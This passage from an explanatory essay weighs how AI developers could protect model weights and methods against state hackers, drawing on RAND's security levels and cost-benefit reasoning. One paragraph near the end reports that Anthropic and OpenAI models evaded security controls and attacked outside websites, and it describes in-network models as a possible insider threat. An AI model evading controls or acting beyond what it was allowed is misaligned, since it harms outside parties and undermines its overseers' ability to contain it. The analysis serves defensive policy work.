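Many contractors struggle to meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, yet that standard is only one item on RAND's list for SL3. An AI company that met all 110 would still fall well short of the security RAND thinks it needs against a leading intelligence service.

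Higher levels also need more independent barriers, so that one mistake does not expose the weights. RAND asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker with a 50 percent chance of getting through each barrier would get through both at SL3 25 percent of the time, all four at SL4 about 6 percent of the time and all eight at SL5 about 0.4 percent of the time. Real barriers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who controls several of them, so the true protection would be lower.

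RAND's security levels rest on expert judgment, not on a comparison of break-ins at companies with different defenses. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about what would stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

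### What companies and governments have done

By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies that tied their safeguards to how dangerous a model was. RAND observed that such policies did not yet contain concrete security plans and offered its security levels as a rough blueprint. At about that time, OpenAI said, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that outsiders could use its best models only through an online interface, which kept the weights under control. This restriction stops customers from copying the weights but does little against someone who breaks into the servers.

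Outsiders cannot easily tell which of RAND's security levels a company has reached, because companies do not publish this information. The speaker in *Security* had to estimate it. Companies have a good reason for secrecy, since a list of missing protections would help attackers. But unless an independent assessor can inspect a company in private, the public has the same problem judging its security that the Pentagon has with its contractors.

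In a 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up five similar levels for protecting methods, with help from 20 experts. They think most leading developers may already take many of the measures in the lowest two levels and could probably start on the third now. The fourth and fifth, meant to protect against state hackers, would require major changes to how a company works and possibly government support.

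*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), from another group, proposes a usable specification for the top level, with requirements for AI data centers that would still let researchers work productively. Companies can build toward a written standard, but having one does not show that a data center that met it would keep a state out.

Governments have acted more against copying than against weak security, and none of the three measures described here requires AI companies to be able to withstand a foreign intelligence service. The US agencies' advisory recommended ways to limit distillation, and the State Department punished firms linked to Ding. Luz Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that China proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

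### How AI changes the cost of an intrusion

The supply of skilled people has always limited state hacking. The hacking company i-Soon charged about $10,000 or more for each email inbox it hacked, which is too much to spend on targets of doubtful value. If AI does part of the work, one operator can attempt more intrusions, and small suppliers become worth attacking.

Making more attempts can raise an attacker's overall chance of success even if each attempt is no better than before. Suppose an intrusion has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, with 20 attempts, and about 87 percent with 200. RAND based its levels partly on how many operations each kind of attacker could carry out, and warned that its estimates could change. If AI makes advanced operations cheap, a company may need SL4 against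 attackers for whom SL3 used to be enough.

There is evidence that attackers now use AI in real operations. According to Luz Ding and Anderson, the security firm CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so hackers can run the models on their own computers without supervision. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot removed dangerous hacking data from a recent model, which still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important test of hacking ability.

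AI may also make it harder to identify the attackers. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. RSA reportedly got its first clue from the hours the intruders worked, but software can run at any hour, and hackers in several countries may use the same free model.

AI companies also face a risk from their own systems. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. A model that works inside a company's network, with access to code and documents, could become a new kind of insider threat without anyone recruiting it. Defenders can also use AI, for example to examine far more login records than their staff could read, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

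### Is government-grade security worth the cost?

An AI company that waits until its models are clearly dangerous to strengthen its security may be too late, because secure buildings, vetted staff and trustworthy hardware can take years to arrange. The record of the defense contractors also suggests that ordinary corporate security does not reliably keep states out, even at a large and experienced company. If the public has more to lose from a theft than the company's shareholders do, market pressure alone will produce too little protection.

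Much of the burden of protecting methods against leading state hackers would fall on researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' list of measures includes isolated networks, limits on foreign travel and reviews of what staff publish. At the highest level, it adds on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work. Experts who favored such measures and those who stressed the burden mostly agreed that the measures would help and that they would be burdensome, but disagreed about whether the secrets justified them.

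A rough calculation shows when strict security would help a company keep its lead. Suppose it slows the company's research by 10 percent, a loss of 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose also that without it, there is a 20 percent chance each year that a rival steals a model and gains six and a half months. The expected loss from theft is 0.2 × 6.5, or 1.3 months, about the same as the loss from security. If rivals were only three months behind, the expected loss from theft would fall to 0.6 months, and security would set the company back more than theft would. The calculation covers only competition between companies and leaves out the harm someone could do with a stolen model, which is the main reason to want more protection than a company would choose for its own benefit.

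The same reasoning supports the objection that strict security gains little when freely available models trail the best by only months. The objection is strongest for ordinary commercial models, but the gap might not stay so small. If the US agencies are right, Chinese companies have kept up partly by copying, and less copying would leave them further behind. But protecting the weights would not by itself stop mass querying. Free models may also become scarcer. Alibaba released the latest version of its main model without the weights, and China's draft export rules could restrict foreign use of models it considers "world-leading".

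Secrecy has drawbacks outside the company too. Publication reviews and strict compartments would make it harder for other scientists to build on the work or find mistakes in it. They could also hide misconduct, just as secrecy about contractors' losses has made it hard for the public to judge how well the Pentagon protects its weapons.

Tighter security also risks concentrating power. If only a few dozen people can access the most capable models, fewer colleagues can notice or resist misuse. A government that provides guards, vetting and secure buildings will also gain influence over the company. Protected whistleblower channels and outside inspectors with security clearances could reduce these dangers, but the company would have to arrange both before it restricted access.

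Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second. The heaviest restrictions would then apply to a few servers and the people who run them, while most researchers could still talk to each other freely. A capable state could still steal the methods, but it could use them only if it had the chips and engineers to train its own models.
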